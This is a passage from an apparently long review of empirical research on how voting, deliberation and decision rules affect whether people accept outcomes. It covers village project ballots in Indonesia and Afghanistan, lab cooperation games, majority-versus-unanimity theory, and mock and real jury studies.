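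Arnesen's result conflicts less than it seems to with the classroom finding that felt influence makes a procedure fairer. Fairness and acceptance are separate, and the classes also rated voting as fairer without becoming more accepting of the result. Surveys may also understate the value of taking part, because respondents only read about having influence, whereas the students voted and had to live with the result.

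Another possible remedy for losers' discontent is to explain the decision to them. *A matter of life or death* (Christensen, Himmelroos and Setälä, 2019) tested this in Finland in December 2017, while parliament was considering a citizens' initiative to legalise euthanasia. The study asked 1,243 people to imagine that a group of experts, ordinary citizens or members of parliament had discussed the question and recommended for or against allowing euthanasia. Half of the descriptions included an argument for the recommendation. The argument for allowing euthanasia was that patients in intolerable pain should not have to endure it against their will, and the argument against was that euthanasia is a slippery slope that weakens respect for human life.

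Respondents who got the recommendation they wanted approved of the process about 0.1 more on a scale from 0 to 1. Recommendations from experts scored higher than those from politicians on an index of perceived legitimacy and on confidence in political decision-making. Recommendations from ordinary citizens scored higher than those from politicians only on the legitimacy index.

Giving an argument for the decision had no overall effect on approval, but it widened the gap between winners and losers. Averaged over the three kinds of group, winners' approval of the process exceeded losers' by 0.11 without an argument and by 0.19 with one. Most of the widening came from winners, whose approval rose by 0.06 when they read an argument, while losers' approval fell by 0.02. These averages give only weak support to Christensen and colleagues' suggestion that an unwelcome argument can backfire.

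Even that interpretation is uncertain, because about 71% of the sample supported euthanasia and only 10% opposed it. Most losers therefore read the slippery-slope argument, and most winners read the one about patients' wishes. If the slippery-slope argument was less convincing, that alone would have widened the gap. Both were also stock arguments that respondents had probably heard many times. The study shows that familiar arguments don't console losers, but a reply to their actual objections might do better.

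The largest of these tests found that procedure had little effect on people's ratings, but that people cared about more than getting their own way. Wratil and Waeckerle (2023), in *Majority representation and legitimacy*, surveyed 4,176 people in France, Germany, Italy, Poland and Spain. Each person rated five hypothetical EU decisions on matters such as environmental protection and distributing refugees between countries. The descriptions randomly varied the content of the decision, whether most people in the EU and in the respondent's country supported it, and how the EU had reached it.

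Respondents rated a decision 1.54 points more legitimate on a seven-point scale if it matched their own view. Support from majorities in both the EU and their own country added 0.35 points, and a vote against the decision by their own government subtracted 0.11. Neither public consultation nor the size of the majority in the European Parliament had a significant effect. Respondents' willingness to accept the decision followed the same pattern.

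Majority support helped just as much when respondents disliked the decision as when they liked it. It helped more among people who had taken longer to state their own views, which Wratil and Waeckerle treat as a sign of weak opinions. They conclude that such people use majority opinion as a clue that a decision is sound. Voting may therefore be useful for a reason that has little to do with influence, because the losers learn how many people disagreed with them, which they wouldn't learn if a teacher happened to choose what most of the class wanted.

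An earlier study found no comparable benefit. *Responsiveness Beyond Policy Satisfaction* (Esaiasson, Gilljam and Persson, 2016) followed residents' reactions to a plan to reorganise local schools. Adapting the decision to majority opinion didn't significantly help after accounting for residents' own preferences. However, the residents were asked what they believed the majority wanted, whereas participants in the EU experiment were told. Losers who overestimate how many others share their view may need to see the actual numbers.

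### What the defenders of fair procedures can reply

Tom Tyler, who helped develop the relational explanation of voice, advises authorities to act so that people judge their procedures to be just. The Swedish results directly challenge that advice, at least as a way of winning acceptance for unpopular policies, but its defenders have several good replies.

One limitation is that the comparison between outcome and procedure was uneven. With two options, going from losing to winning is the largest possible change in outcome, while most of the procedures were respectable ones that any democracy might use. An experiment comparing honest courts with corrupt ones would probably find a larger effect of procedure. Esaiasson and colleagues largely accept this limitation. Their conclusion concerns a "decent democratic authority" that considers improving its existing arrangements, so it doesn't justify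 abandoning honest vote counting.

The experiments also left out much of what Tyler's theory emphasises. Research on fair procedures usually focuses on voice, consistency and dignity, meaning respectful treatment by those in charge. The Swedish team varied voice in two experiments and neutrality in one, but never directly varied how respectfully the authority treated people. A vignette about a referendum can't reproduce the experience of being refused a permit by a rude official. This defence of the theory works better for courts and police stations than for groups making a common decision, where there may be no one in a position to treat the losers well or badly.

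A procedure may also win over members who believe in it even if it has no effect on the average member. In *Does multilevel government increase legitimacy?*, 1,855 Norwegians were asked whether they would accept a decision by their municipality, their county or the national government to close a local educational institution. People who favoured decentralisation were more supportive of decisions by local and regional government, and of national decisions in which those lower levels had taken part.

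Werner and Marien (2022), in *Process vs. Outcome?*, argue that researchers should compare participatory procedures with representative decision-making as it works in practice, rather than with an ideal in which losers are as content as winners. Suppose that losers rate the fairness of a council's decision at 3 and winners rate it at 5, while a referendum gets 4 and 6. The gap between winners and losers is the same, but both groups consider the referendum fairer. In the 12 experiments they examined, participation raised perceived fairness, even among people who disliked the outcome. This is a benefit, but the Swedish classes show why it need not lead to greater acceptance.

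Tyler's strongest remaining claim is that fair procedures may slowly build trust in an institution, and that this trust may help it through later unpopular decisions. Esaiasson and colleagues accept that this is possible, and experiments with a single decision can't rule it out. But the effects of losing also accumulate. In January 2019, before a real referendum in Ireland, the experiment in *The effect of accumulated losses on perceptions of legitimacy* randomly assigned 2,146 people to win or lose in each of three referendums. Each additional loss reduced their acceptance of the decision and their belief that the process was legitimate. People who lost all three also considered the political system as a whole less legitimate, even though each decision had come from a direct vote, the procedure that the Swedish students rated fairest.

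## Village votes compared with village meetings in Indonesia and Afghanistan

Researchers in Indonesia and Afghanistan randomly assigned villages in development programmes to choose projects by ballot or at a meeting. The choices included whether to build a road or a well and which neighbourhood would get it. In both countries villagers were more satisfied after a ballot, although ballots changed which projects were chosen less than one might expect. Laboratory experiments provide some evidence that voting for a rule also affects how people behave under it.

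### How 49 Indonesian villages chose their projects

*Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods* (Olken 2010) describes an experiment in 49 villages on Java, Sumatra and Sulawesi. The villages belonged to a national programme that the Indonesian government funded with a World Bank loan. Each year, every village proposed two small building projects, a general project and a women's project that only women could choose.

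The process had three steps, and Olken varied only the middle one:

1. Each village consisted of several hamlets, some of them a kilometre or two apart. Every hamlet held small meetings and nominated one general project and one women's project.
2. In 32 villages, hamlet representatives and village leaders met, discussed the nominations and settled on a general project, while women representatives chose the women's project at a separate meeting. In the other 17 villages, all adults could vote. Men received one ballot paper and women received two, and the project with the most votes won.
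3. A forum of representatives from neighbouring villages decided which proposals to pay for.

After the second step, interviewers questioned five people in each village about the result.

About 48 people attended a typical meeting, in villages with an average population of 2,200. The ballots drew an average of 807 voters, or 79% of those eligible. Voting took about ten minutes, whereas a meeting took about three hours. The ballot replaced discussion with voting and also included most of the adults whom the meetings had left out. The experiment cannot separate the effects of these two changes, so it doesn't show how villagers would have felt about a discussion that included everyone.

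In North Sumatra, villagers knew which procedure their village would use before they nominated projects, and the ballot villages nominated more roads and fewer water projects than the meeting villages. In the other two regions, the lists were already final when villagers learned the procedure. Olken got similar results in both cases, so the different lists probably don't explain the effects of the ballot.

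### More satisfaction with the same kinds of project

The ballots hardly affected what kind of general project a village proposed. Roads and bridges made up 59% of general projects in ballot villages and 61% in meeting villages. But villagers who had voted thought much better of the result:

- 21 percentage points more said that the chosen project matched their wishes.
- 18 points more expected to benefit from it personally.
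- 13 points more were satisfied with the programme as a whole.
- 17 points more said they would contribute labour, money or food if the project went ahead.

The first three figures look large partly because they count everyone who chose either of the top two of four answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average rating of how well the project matched people's wishes rose by only 0.059. One step on a four-answer scale is a third of its length, so if 21 villagers in every 100 moved up one step, the average would rise by 0.07. The ballots seem to have raised quite a few people's ratings slightly, rather than moving people from the bottom of the scale to the top.

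Perceived fairness rose by 0.060 on the same scale. In the Swedish classes, voting rather than letting the teacher decide had raised it more than four times as much, although the students were rating the procedure and the villagers were rating the chosen proposal. The effect on fairness was larger in poorer villages, at about 0.13 where household spending was near the bottom of the range and roughly zero where it was near the top.

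The increase in planned contributions is harder to reconcile with the small total effect of procedure on acceptance in the Swedish data. The estimate of the increase is imprecise, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 28 points. Villagers also risked little by promising to help, because their village might never get the money, and the forum eventually funded only 12 of the 49 general projects. None of these figures is limited to villagers on the losing side, so the average could have risen even if a group of villagers resented the result.

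### Did the vote or the project please them?

Villagers might have been happier simply because the ballots chose better projects. The types of general project stayed the same, but their locations shifted towards smaller hamlets closer to the village centre. The change in location could matter a great deal, since almost everyone Olken interviewed would rather have a second-best project in their own hamlet than their favourite kind too far away to use.

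Olken therefore compared villagers whose projects suited them equally well. He controlled for the type of project, whether it was in the respondent's hamlet, whether it was the type the respondent had ranked first before the decision, and whether it was the respondent's favourite on the final list. With these controls, the ballot's effect on the match with people's wishes fell from 0.059 to 0.045, and its effect on satisfaction with the programme fell from 0.103 to 0.087. The increase in planned contributions fell from 17 points to 10.

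Most of the gain in satisfaction remains after the controls, which is good evidence that the process itself mattered. Olken says that the controls don't substantially reduce the effects, but the effect on planned contributions fell by two-fifths. But the controls may remove too much, because interviewers asked people for their favourite on the list only after the village had chosen, and some voters may have adopted the winner as their favourite because it won.

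The project itself also mattered. Having it in their own hamlet raised the match with villagers' wishes by 0.096, more than the ballot did.

Olken's other argument relies on the women's project. Men had no vote on it under either procedure, so if taking part is what satisfies people, the ballot should have improved men's opinion of the general project but not of the women's. The effects on a scale from 0 to 1 were:

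| Question | General project, men | General project, women | Women's project, men | Women's project, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did it match your wishes? | 0.107 | 0.104 | 0.010 | 0.071 |
| Was the chosen proposal fair? | 0.094 | 0.118 | 0.011 | 0.070 |
| Did it match the people's aspirations? | 0.071 | 0.110 | 0.000 | 0.059 |
| Will you use it? | 0.076 | 0.176 | 0.098 | 0.108 |

The first three rows fit the prediction well, but the last does not. People in ballot villages were more likely than those in meeting villages to say they would use the women's project, and the difference was nearly as large for men as for women, although neither estimate is precise. With only 17 ballot villages, the gap of about 0.06 between men's and women's opinions of the women's project could also be chance. The comparison supports Olken's conclusion, but the results that control for the chosen project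 support it more strongly.

### Promises, politeness and novelty

Village leaders may have promised people other benefits in return for supporting a project. One village head wanted to steer money to Hamlet Five, a part of his village whose support he needed in his coming election. When he learned there would be a ballot, he persuaded people in Hamlet Four to vote for Hamlet Five's project by promising to lobby the district government for a road for them later. If such deals were common, villagers might have been pleased about the promises rather than the vote.

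Olken found little direct sign of this. Only two respondents reported campaign parties, and two reported that anyone had offered them something. But respondents in ballot villages were 34 percentage points more likely to say that someone had tried to win their support, and nobody recorded what was said in those conversations. Olken thinks participation is the more likely explanation but leaves the question open. The two explanations overlap, because the village head had to bargain with Hamlet Four only after its residents got the vote.

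Another possibility is that villagers told interviewers what they thought programme staff wanted to hear. If the ballots had made people more complimentary in general, ratings of Indonesia's president and the village head should have risen too, but neither changed significantly. Villagers could still have been polite about the programme itself, since the interviewers were obviously interested in its new procedure.

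Respondents also had to name the type and location of the chosen projects. Those in ballot villages were 19 points more likely to get the general project right and 25 points more likely to get the women's project right, and politeness can't explain differences on a factual question. This better knowledge may explain part of the higher satisfaction, because people who haven't heard which project won are unlikely to say that it matched their wishes. The meeting villages might therefore have closed some of the gap just by publicising their decisions better.

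Novelty is the hardest explanation to test. The meeting villages had already received an average of nearly two projects each from the programme, so meetings were familiar and ballots were new. Olken's fieldwork lasted only from September 2005 to January 2006, and he concedes that satisfaction might fade if people noticed that the ballots kept producing the same projects. Leaders might also learn to control the nominations or campaign more effectively.

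### Ballots in 250 Afghan villages

A larger experiment in Afghanistan measured villagers' opinions after a longer delay. Beath, Christia and Enikolopov (2017), in *Direct democracy and resource allocation*, studied 250 villages in a government programme that gave each village a grant averaging about $31,000. Each village elected a development council with equal numbers of men and women, which consulted residents and listed possible projects. In half the villages, all adults could then choose from the list by secret ballot. In the other half, the council held an open meeting and then made the final choice itself.

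These meetings were much better attended than the Indonesian ones. An average of 143 villagers came, about a third of the adults, compared with an average of 251 voters, just over 60% of adults, in the ballot villages. But attending did not give villagers much influence. About half of the council members spoke, compared with one in eight of the other men and one in twenty of the other women. Observers judged that the council had the most influence at 98% of the meetings and settled the matter alone at 35%.

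Months before the decision, researchers had asked three groups which project they wanted: male leaders, leading women and ordinary male heads of household. In a January 2013 draft, Beath and colleagues report how often the project that a village put first was the one each group favoured most:

| Whose favourite came first | Meeting villages | Change with a ballot |
|---|---|---|
| Male leaders | 37% | −14.5 points |
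| Leading women | 25% | −11.3 points |
| Ordinary men | 33% | −7.2 points, not significant |

Voting reduced the leaders' influence without measurably increasing that of ordinary men. A more detailed analysis in the October 2013 draft also found that male leaders' preferences affected the choice only in the meeting villages, while ordinary men's preferences affected it about equally under both procedures.

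Ballots favoured electricity, which came first in 37.5% of ballot villages and 18.8% of meeting villages. Beath and colleagues find this somewhat puzzling, because they see no good theoretical reason for ballots to favour one type of project. The increase was significant only where neither leaders nor ordinary men had wanted electricity most. Ordinary women, who cast nearly half the votes, may have wanted it, but nobody had asked them for their preferences beforehand.

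The ballots also seem to have weakened village headmen's influence over where projects went. Projects in ballot villages were about two-thirds farther from the headman's house than in meeting villages, though this estimate is only borderline significant. The pattern was absent for headmen who took office after the village had chosen its projects. This is consistent with headmen at the meetings having steered wells and canals towards their homes.

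Voting by ballot slightly improved villagers' opinions. At least nine months after the choice, interviewers asked whether people were satisfied with their leaders' work, whether they disagreed with a recent decision by them, whether the leaders deserved credit for economic improvements, and whether their own household was better off than a year before. Averaged over the four questions, answers were 0.084 standard deviations more favourable in ballot villages than in meeting villages. The effect was 0.067 for men and 0.111 for women. Accounting for the type of project and whose preferences it matched reduced the overall effect only slightly, to 0.073.

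The delay makes it less likely that the effect of a ballot is only due to novelty. It does not rule out a novelty effect in Indonesia, because the two surveys measured different things. Afghan respondents judged their leaders and their economic situation, whereas Olken asked mainly about the project and found no change in ratings of the village head. Most Afghan projects were also under way by the time of the survey, so some respondents may have been reacting to visible building work.

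Beath and colleagues (2017) found no systematic evidence that choosing a project by ballot increased its average impact, although villagers thought better of their leaders and the local economy when projects were chosen this way. The lack of measurable improvement in the projects is disappointing for anyone who, like Estlund, thinks a legitimate procedure must tend to reach good decisions.

A ballot also left villagers dependent on whoever drew up the list of options. In both kinds of Afghan village, 40% of the men interviewed after the decision said some important projects had not been considered. In Indonesia, ballots moved women's projects to poorer hamlets, but the winning types of project were closer to what village leaders wanted. Olken suspects that poor women had little say in what their hamlets nominated and then voted for whatever was nearby.

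Beath and colleagues suggest two reasons why ballots may have affected the choice of project more in Afghanistan than in Indonesia. Indonesian villages received general projects regularly, so leaders could trade this year's project for next year's, whereas Afghan villages had no assurance of another grant. Indonesia had also recently made village leaders more accountable. Beath and colleagues also point out that the Afghan study covered 250 villages and the Indonesian study 49, so some effects could be detectable only in the larger sample.

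### Whether a vote changes what people do

Planned labour is the closest of Olken's measures to compliance. In ballot villages, 84% of respondents planned to work on the project, compared with 70% in meeting villages. His study ended before construction began, so it doesn't measure how many of them went on to do the work.

Even a count of the people who turned up can be misleading if groups choose their own rules, because a group that votes to fine free riders probably contains more people who would have cooperated anyway. Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, designed a laboratory experiment to remove this selection effect. It used the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect.

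After playing for a while, the players voted on a rule to fine anyone who defected against a cooperating partner. The computer then randomly followed or ignored the vote, and when it ignored the vote, it imposed the rule on some groups and not on others. The same rule raised cooperation more when the group had chosen it by vote than when the computer had imposed it.

This comparison alone does not remove the selection effect. Suppose the rule's supporters cooperate 70% of the time under it and its opponents 30%, no matter who introduced it. If half of all players support the rule, groups that have it imposed on them will cooperate 50% of the time on average. But a group of four that votes for it might have three supporters and one opponent. That group would cooperate 60% of the time, and the ten-point difference would come entirely from its larger share of supporters.

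Everyone in the experiment voted, including players whose votes the computer then ignored, so the researchers could compare supporters with supporters and opponents with opponents. In the example, this comparison would show no difference, since supporters cooperate 70% of the time in either case. In the real data, Dal Bó and colleagues still found more cooperation when the players' votes had decided the rule.

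A later paper, *The Democracy Effect*, reanalysed the same data with a different correction. This correction weights the behaviour of supporters and opponents under a chosen rule by their shares of all players, rather than their shares of the groups that voted yes. In the example, weighting 70% and 30% equally gives 50%, the same as under the imposed rule, so the false effect disappears. The effect in the 2010 experiment remained after this correction, but the paper found no such effect in another experiment, in which players worked at a task and their pay did not depend on others' effort.

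The difference between the two experiments suggests that a vote works partly by changing what people expect of one another. Cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma is less risky for someone who expects the other player to cooperate too. Learning that most of the group voted for the rule gives players a reason to expect this that they lack when the computer imposes it. In the individual task, other people's intentions did not affect a player's pay. If this is right, players were more willing to obey the rule partly because they had learned that others supported it, and not only because they had had a say in it. Other people's support had also made decisions seem more legitimate in the EU survey. This explanation is tentative because the experiments differed in other ways.

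Building a village road resembles the prisoner's dilemma more than the individual task. One person's day of digging achieves little unless others dig too, and after a ballot with 807 voters, everyone knows how much support the road has. So Olken's respondents may well have meant what they said about contributing, though a laboratory game between strangers is weak evidence of how neighbours behave when they can see who stayed at home.

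Discussion did better in a laboratory experiment in Nairobi with 570 people than the village results might suggest. Grillos (2021), in *Participation Improves Collective Decisions (When It Involves Deliberation)*, had groups earn money for a shared fund through a joint task and randomly varied how members took part in decisions. Taking part improved the groups' decisions when it involved deliberation.

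This doesn't contradict the village experiments, because Grillos studied the quality of decisions, not whether people were content with them. The discussions probably differed too. At the Afghan meetings, most people outside the council said nothing, so they had little chance to improve the decision by giving their reasons. Villages can also combine discussion and voting. In the Indonesian ballot villages, small hamlet meetings drew up the list of projects, and then everyone voted on them.

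## Unanimity, consensus and majority rule in juries and small groups

The Indonesian villages put forward whichever project got the most votes, but a group voting on a single proposal has to decide how many members must support it. Majority rule can leave almost half the group on the losing side, while a unanimity rule gives every member a veto. In theory, members get their way more often under majority rule. Experiments with juries suggest that unanimity makes jurors discuss a case more thoroughly and gets those in the minority to say more, but some members may agree only because the rule requires it.

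### Why majority rule produces the most winners

Suppose five members will vote on a proposal. None of them knows yet which side she will take, and each is equally likely to favour or oppose it, whatever the others think. In 1969 the political scientist Douglas Rae argued that a member in this position should want majority rule, because it gives her the best chance of getting her way. Taylor (1969) gave the mathematical proof in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*.

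Under majority rule, a member of a five-person group gets her way if at least two of the other four vote as she does, whether she favours or opposes the proposal. The other four can vote in 16 equally likely ways, and in 11 of these at least two vote as she does. Her chance of getting her way is therefore 11/16, or 0.6875.

In a five-member group that needs unanimity to pass a proposal, a member who opposes it always gets her way. If she favours it, the other four must agree, which happens in one case in 16 if members vote independently and are equally likely to vote either way. Her overall chance of getting her way is therefore 17/32, or 0.531, hardly better than a coin toss.

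| Votes needed to pass | Chance of getting her way if she favours it | If she opposes it | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 0.6875 | 0.6875 | 0.6875 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.3125 | 0.9375 | 0.625 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.0625 | 1 | 0.531 |

Majority rule satisfies the larger side in every vote, so no other rule can satisfy more people on average. If all members are in the same position beforehand, majority rule therefore gives each of them the best chance of getting her way. This holds even when the probability of favouring a proposal is not one half. If each member favours a proposal with probability 0.9, she has a 0.90 chance of getting her way under majority rule and a 0.69 chance under unanimity.

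The Swedish experiments found that acceptance depended far more on whether people got the outcome they preferred than on the procedure, so a rule that gives the most people their preferred outcome may well produce the most acceptance. But the theorem covers only choices between two options, and it needs two further assumptions that often fail.

The case for majority rule assumes, among other things, that members don't know which side they will be on. Suppose three members always vote together and the other two always oppose them. Under majority rule, the three always win. Under unanimity, every proposal fails, so if each side makes half the proposals, everyone gets their way half the time. Members' average chance of getting their way is lower under unanimity, at 0.5 rather than 0.6, but the two in the permanent minority would be foolish to prefer majority rule.

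The theorem also gives equal weight to every win and loss. Suppose that whenever the group splits three to two in favour, each opponent would lose three times as much as each supporter would gain. Majority rule would then pass proposals whose total losses exceed their total gains, and requiring four votes would block them. Members who did not yet know which side they would be on would all be better off with the stricter rule. Schmitz and Tröger (2010), in *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule*, prove that majority rule is best in many settings, but another rule can be better for everyone when members' preferences are correlated.

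### What agreement costs

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock compared decision rules by weighing two kinds of cost. External costs are what a member expects to suffer from decisions that others make against her wishes, and they fall to zero under unanimity. Decision-making costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement. They rise as the rule gets stricter, and rise steeply near unanimity because each remaining member can hold out for concessions. Buchanan and Tullock considered the best rule to be the one with the lowest total of the two costs.

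In the group of five, a proposal that a member opposes passes with probability 0.31 if it needs three votes, 0.06 if it needs four and zero if it needs five. Suppose, purely for illustration, that getting three votes takes one hour of her time, four votes take two hours and five votes take six. Her expected total cost in hours then depends on how much she minds losing:

| Votes needed | Losing is as bad as 2 lost hours | As bad as 10 | As bad as 100 |
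|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.6 | 4.1 | 32.3 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 8.3 |
| 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Buchanan and Tullock thought a group should use different rules for different kinds of decision, and saw nothing special about a threshold of one half. Majority rule is the least burdensome rule for a trivial decision, requiring four votes is the least burdensome for a moderately important one, and unanimity is the least burdensome for a grave one.

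This calculation leaves out members who badly want a change and can't get it. A veto protects people only from action, so if the existing arrangement harms them, someone else's veto keeps the harm in place. Rae's calculation counts that as a loss like any other. Unanimity therefore suits decisions where doing nothing is tolerable.

### Sixty-nine juries and one murder trial

Juries allow a direct test of decision rules, since a court can change the number of votes needed for a verdict and keep everything else the same. In 1972 the US Supreme Court allowed states to convict on votes of ten to two or nine to three. Justice White, for the majority, expected jurors to keep listening to the minority until there was nothing more to say, while Justice Douglas, dissenting, expected them to stop as soon as they had the votes. Neither had much evidence. The Court reversed its position in 2020, in *Ramos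 v. Louisiana*, and now requires unanimity to convict someone of a serious crime.

Three psychologists, Reid Hastie, Steven Penrod and Nancy Pennington, tested the question in *Inside the Jury* (1983). According to Moss (1984), in *Book Review*, they recruited 828 people from real jury pools in Massachusetts and divided them into 69 juries of twelve. Every jury watched the same three-hour film of a re-enacted murder trial, in which a man had stabbed another outside a bar and claimed self-defence. The judge told a third of the juries that all twelve must agree, a third that ten were enough, and a third that eight were enough. The jurors privately recorded their preferred verdict before they began, and answered more questions at the end. Saltzburg (1985), in *Understanding the Jury with the Help of Social Science*, reproduces the main results:

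| Votes needed | First-degree murder | Second-degree murder | Manslaughter | Not guilty | Hung jury | Average minutes of deliberation | Average holdouts at a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 12 | 0 | 13 | 7 | 0 | 3 | 138 | 0 |
| 10 of 12 | 5 | 13 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 103 | 1.61 |
| 8 of 12 | 1 | 13 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 75 | 2.89 |

Getting the last four votes almost doubled the deliberation time, which is the kind of burden Buchanan and Tullock described. Three of the four hung juries were also under the unanimity rule. Four hung juries are too few to prove much, but other mock-jury experiments also found that juries tend to hang more often when they must be unanimous.

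The recordings support Douglas's view over White's. Jurors in small factions spoke less when the jury didn't need their votes, and large factions attracted new members faster. Juries that could outvote a minority also tended to vote earlier and to organise the discussion around rival verdicts instead of the evidence. Moss reports that the researchers found these discussions more adversarial, "even combative". The researchers suggested that a large faction may bully its opponents if it can reach a verdict without convincing all of them.

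Ending deliberation once eight jurors agreed would have cut off much useful discussion. In the unanimous juries, 25% of the corrections of mistakes and 34% of the discussion of reasonable doubt came after the largest faction had reached eight members. The outnumbered jurors also sometimes persuaded the majority. In more than 30% of these juries, the final verdict was not the one the faction of eight had wanted.

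### Were the unanimous juries better, or more content?

Hastie and his colleagues believed that unanimity also prevented mistakes. Only juries that could outvote a minority returned first-degree murder verdicts, which the legal experts they consulted thought the evidence could not support. By chance, 28% of jurors in the ten-vote juries had favoured that verdict from the start, compared with 21% in the unanimous juries. To account for this, the researchers compared juries that began with at least four members in favour of first-degree murder. Four of the ten such juries under the ten-vote rule returned that verdict, compared with none of the five under unanimity.

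Saltzburg was not persuaded, and his objections on this point are strong. He thought a reasonable jury could have reached any of the four verdicts. The experts may have called second-degree murder correct because the real jury had chosen it. But that jury had to be unanimous, and unanimous juries may often settle on a middle verdict as a compromise. The numbers are also small, so a result of none in five against four in ten would not be surprising even if the rule had no effect.

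Saltzburg also objected to the test of how majorities treat minorities. Almost all the jurors seem to have served before, and those who knew that unanimity was normal might have concluded that the experimenters wanted them to stop at eight or ten votes. He proposed telling juries that can decide without unanimity to hear everyone out before a majority settles the verdict. This would separate the power to outvote people from the permission to stop listening to them, which the experiment had combined. Discussion before a majority vote did not make the vote seem fairer in the Swedish classes, but those students had no contested evidence to judge.

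The evidence on how jurors felt is mixed. In *Inside the Jury*, jurors who did not need unanimity rated their deliberations as less careful and less serious. Yet jurors in the ten-vote juries reported the most confidence, and even the dissenters among them reported more than jurors on the unanimous juries. Other laboratory studies mostly favour unanimity. *Revisiting the Unanimity Requirement* (Diamond, Rose and Murphy, 2005) summarises several in which jurors who had to agree were more satisfied with the verdict and more confident in it. *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation* (Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker, 2012) cites a 1977 study of mock jurors by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth among those in which unanimity could make a decision seem more legitimate and appropriate.

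Some of this advantage may arise because the averages cover different mixes of jurors. Under a unanimity rule, every juror has voted for the verdict, since a jury with holdouts hangs and has no verdict to rate. Under majority rule, three or four jurors can have voted against it. Their ratings could lower the average even if the rule itself had no effect on how anyone felt. A fair comparison would measure how jurors who started in the minority under each rule felt at the end.

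### Real juries that could outvote a holdout

Mock jurors know that their verdicts have no real consequences. Diamond and colleagues avoided this problem by filming the deliberations of 50 real civil juries in Arizona, with the permission of the state's supreme court. Each jury had eight members and needed six votes for a verdict. Over 95% of jurors agreed to take part, but lawyers and litigants were much less willing, so the study covers only 22% of the eligible trials.

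Most juries argued seriously, and 33 of the 50 reached unanimous verdicts on every claim although they didn't have to. One hung, and 16 ended with at least one holdout. But in 37 cases somebody mentioned before the verdict that only six votes were needed. One foreperson told the others before the first vote, "we don't have to sit here and argue with one person". Six of the 16 juries that ended with holdouts had mentioned the requirement in the first ten minutes, compared with six of the 33 unanimous ones. An early reminder may discourage jurors from settling their differences, though with so few juries the result might be chance.

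Majorities sometimes dismissed the holdouts, although the researchers found that the holdouts' views were neither eccentric nor consistently on the side of plaintiffs or defendants. The rule also created a difficulty that criminal juries don't face. A juror who thinks the defendant owes nothing may be outvoted and then have to help decide how much the defendant should pay, and the courts gave no guidance on her role in that decision.

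Jurors on juries with holdouts rated their jury as less thorough and their fellow jurors as less open-minded than jurors on unanimous juries did. This was true of both the holdouts and the jurors who outvoted them. But all 50 juries worked under the same rule, so the comparison is between juries that agreed and juries that did not. A confusing case or a quarrelsome juror could have prevented agreement and also lowered everyone's opinion of the discussion. The Arizona study therefore supports the laboratory finding but could not establish it alone.

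Requiring unanimity may cause fewer hung juries than critics fear. About 6.2% of criminal juries in large American cities hang. In one set of hung juries, 58% had at least three holdouts, so Diamond and colleagues calculate that allowing ten of twelve jurors to decide would reduce the rate only to about 3.6%.

### The rule changes who speaks

Karpowitz and colleagues tested whether unanimity also helps people who are outnumbered by gender rather than opinion, as women often are on committees. They assigned 470 people to 94 groups of five, with between zero and five women in each, and rolled dice to decide whether each group would use majority rule or unanimity. Before earning money by correcting spelling mistakes, the members discussed principles of fair distribution and chose by secret ballot how to share the earnings. They could, for example, let everyone keep what they earned or guarantee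 a minimum income. The discussions lasted 25 minutes on average, and separate microphones recorded how long each person spoke.

With five members, an equal share of the talk is 20%. The average woman and the average man in the mixed groups had these shares:

| Women in the group | Majority rule: each woman | Each man | Unanimity: each woman | Each man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 21.8% | 17.9% | 20.5% |
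| 2 | 16.6% | 22.2% | 17.6% | 21.6% |
| 3 | 16.3% | 25.5% | 17.3% | 24.0% |
| 4 | 20.4% | 18.3% | 17.8% | 28.9% |

A woman alone among four men spoke for about two-thirds of an equal share of the time under majority rule, and for nearly all of it under unanimity. A man alone among four women also benefited from unanimity, but under it he spoke far more than any of the women. Unanimity seems to help whichever sex is outnumbered, so it closes the gap in speaking time when women are the minority and opens one when men are. Women in the majority were better off under majority rule, at least when there were four of them.

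Karpowitz and colleagues think the rules set different norms. Under unanimity, any member can block the decision, so the group has a reason to hear from everyone. Under majority rule, three of the five members can decide without the other two, who may then conclude that speaking is pointless. The result held when the researchers controlled for members' views on equality and for whether they already agreed with the majority, so differences in opinion do not explain it.

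Members who spoke for longer were more likely to be named afterwards as the most influential. In *Gender Inequality in Deliberation*, Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant trace part of the pattern to interruptions. When women were few and the group used majority rule, the interruptions they received were negative on balance, and they lost influence in their own eyes and in other people's. Under unanimity, or when there were many women, the interruptions were positive on balance.

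Each figure in the table comes from only six to ten groups. Under majority rule, having three women in the group did not close the gap, although the theory implies that it should. The researchers recruited only white, non-Hispanic participants at two sites, because studying race as well would have required many more groups. The evidence supports the interaction between the rule and the number of women reasonably well, but it does not establish the exact number at which women start to speak equally.

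The voice experiments showed that people judge a procedure fairer when they have had a say. A rule that gets quiet members to speak might therefore improve perceived fairness even if it does not change the decision. However, a larger share of the talk does not necessarily mean greater satisfaction.

### A veto can also keep people quiet

David Austen-Smith and Timothy Feddersen think unanimity makes people less candid. In their work, as Kellogg Insight describes it, members with a veto feel less need to share what they know because they can always keep things as they are. The two theorists think majority rule can lead to better-informed discussion.

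A unanimity rule can also lead jurors to vote against their own evidence. Suppose three jurors each privately receive a clue about a defendant, each clue is right 70% of the time, and conviction needs all three votes. A juror whose clue points to innocence reasons that her vote matters only if the other two vote to convict. If they are voting according to their clues, two clues point to guilt and only hers to innocence. Given equal odds at the start, the defendant is then guilty with probability 0.7, so she should vote to convict.

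*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) found this behavior in groups of three or six people facing an equivalent problem. Under unanimity, a large fraction voted for the equivalent of conviction when their own information indicated innocence. A unanimous vote therefore does not prove that every member's evidence supported the same verdict.

This seems to conflict with the mock juries, which discussed the evidence more thoroughly when they had to be unanimous. The results may differ because jurors have all watched the same trial, so they have little private information to withhold, and a dissenter gains by arguing. A company board member who knows something awkward about her own department, however, may prefer to say nothing and use her veto.

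### Consensus and structured disagreement in teams

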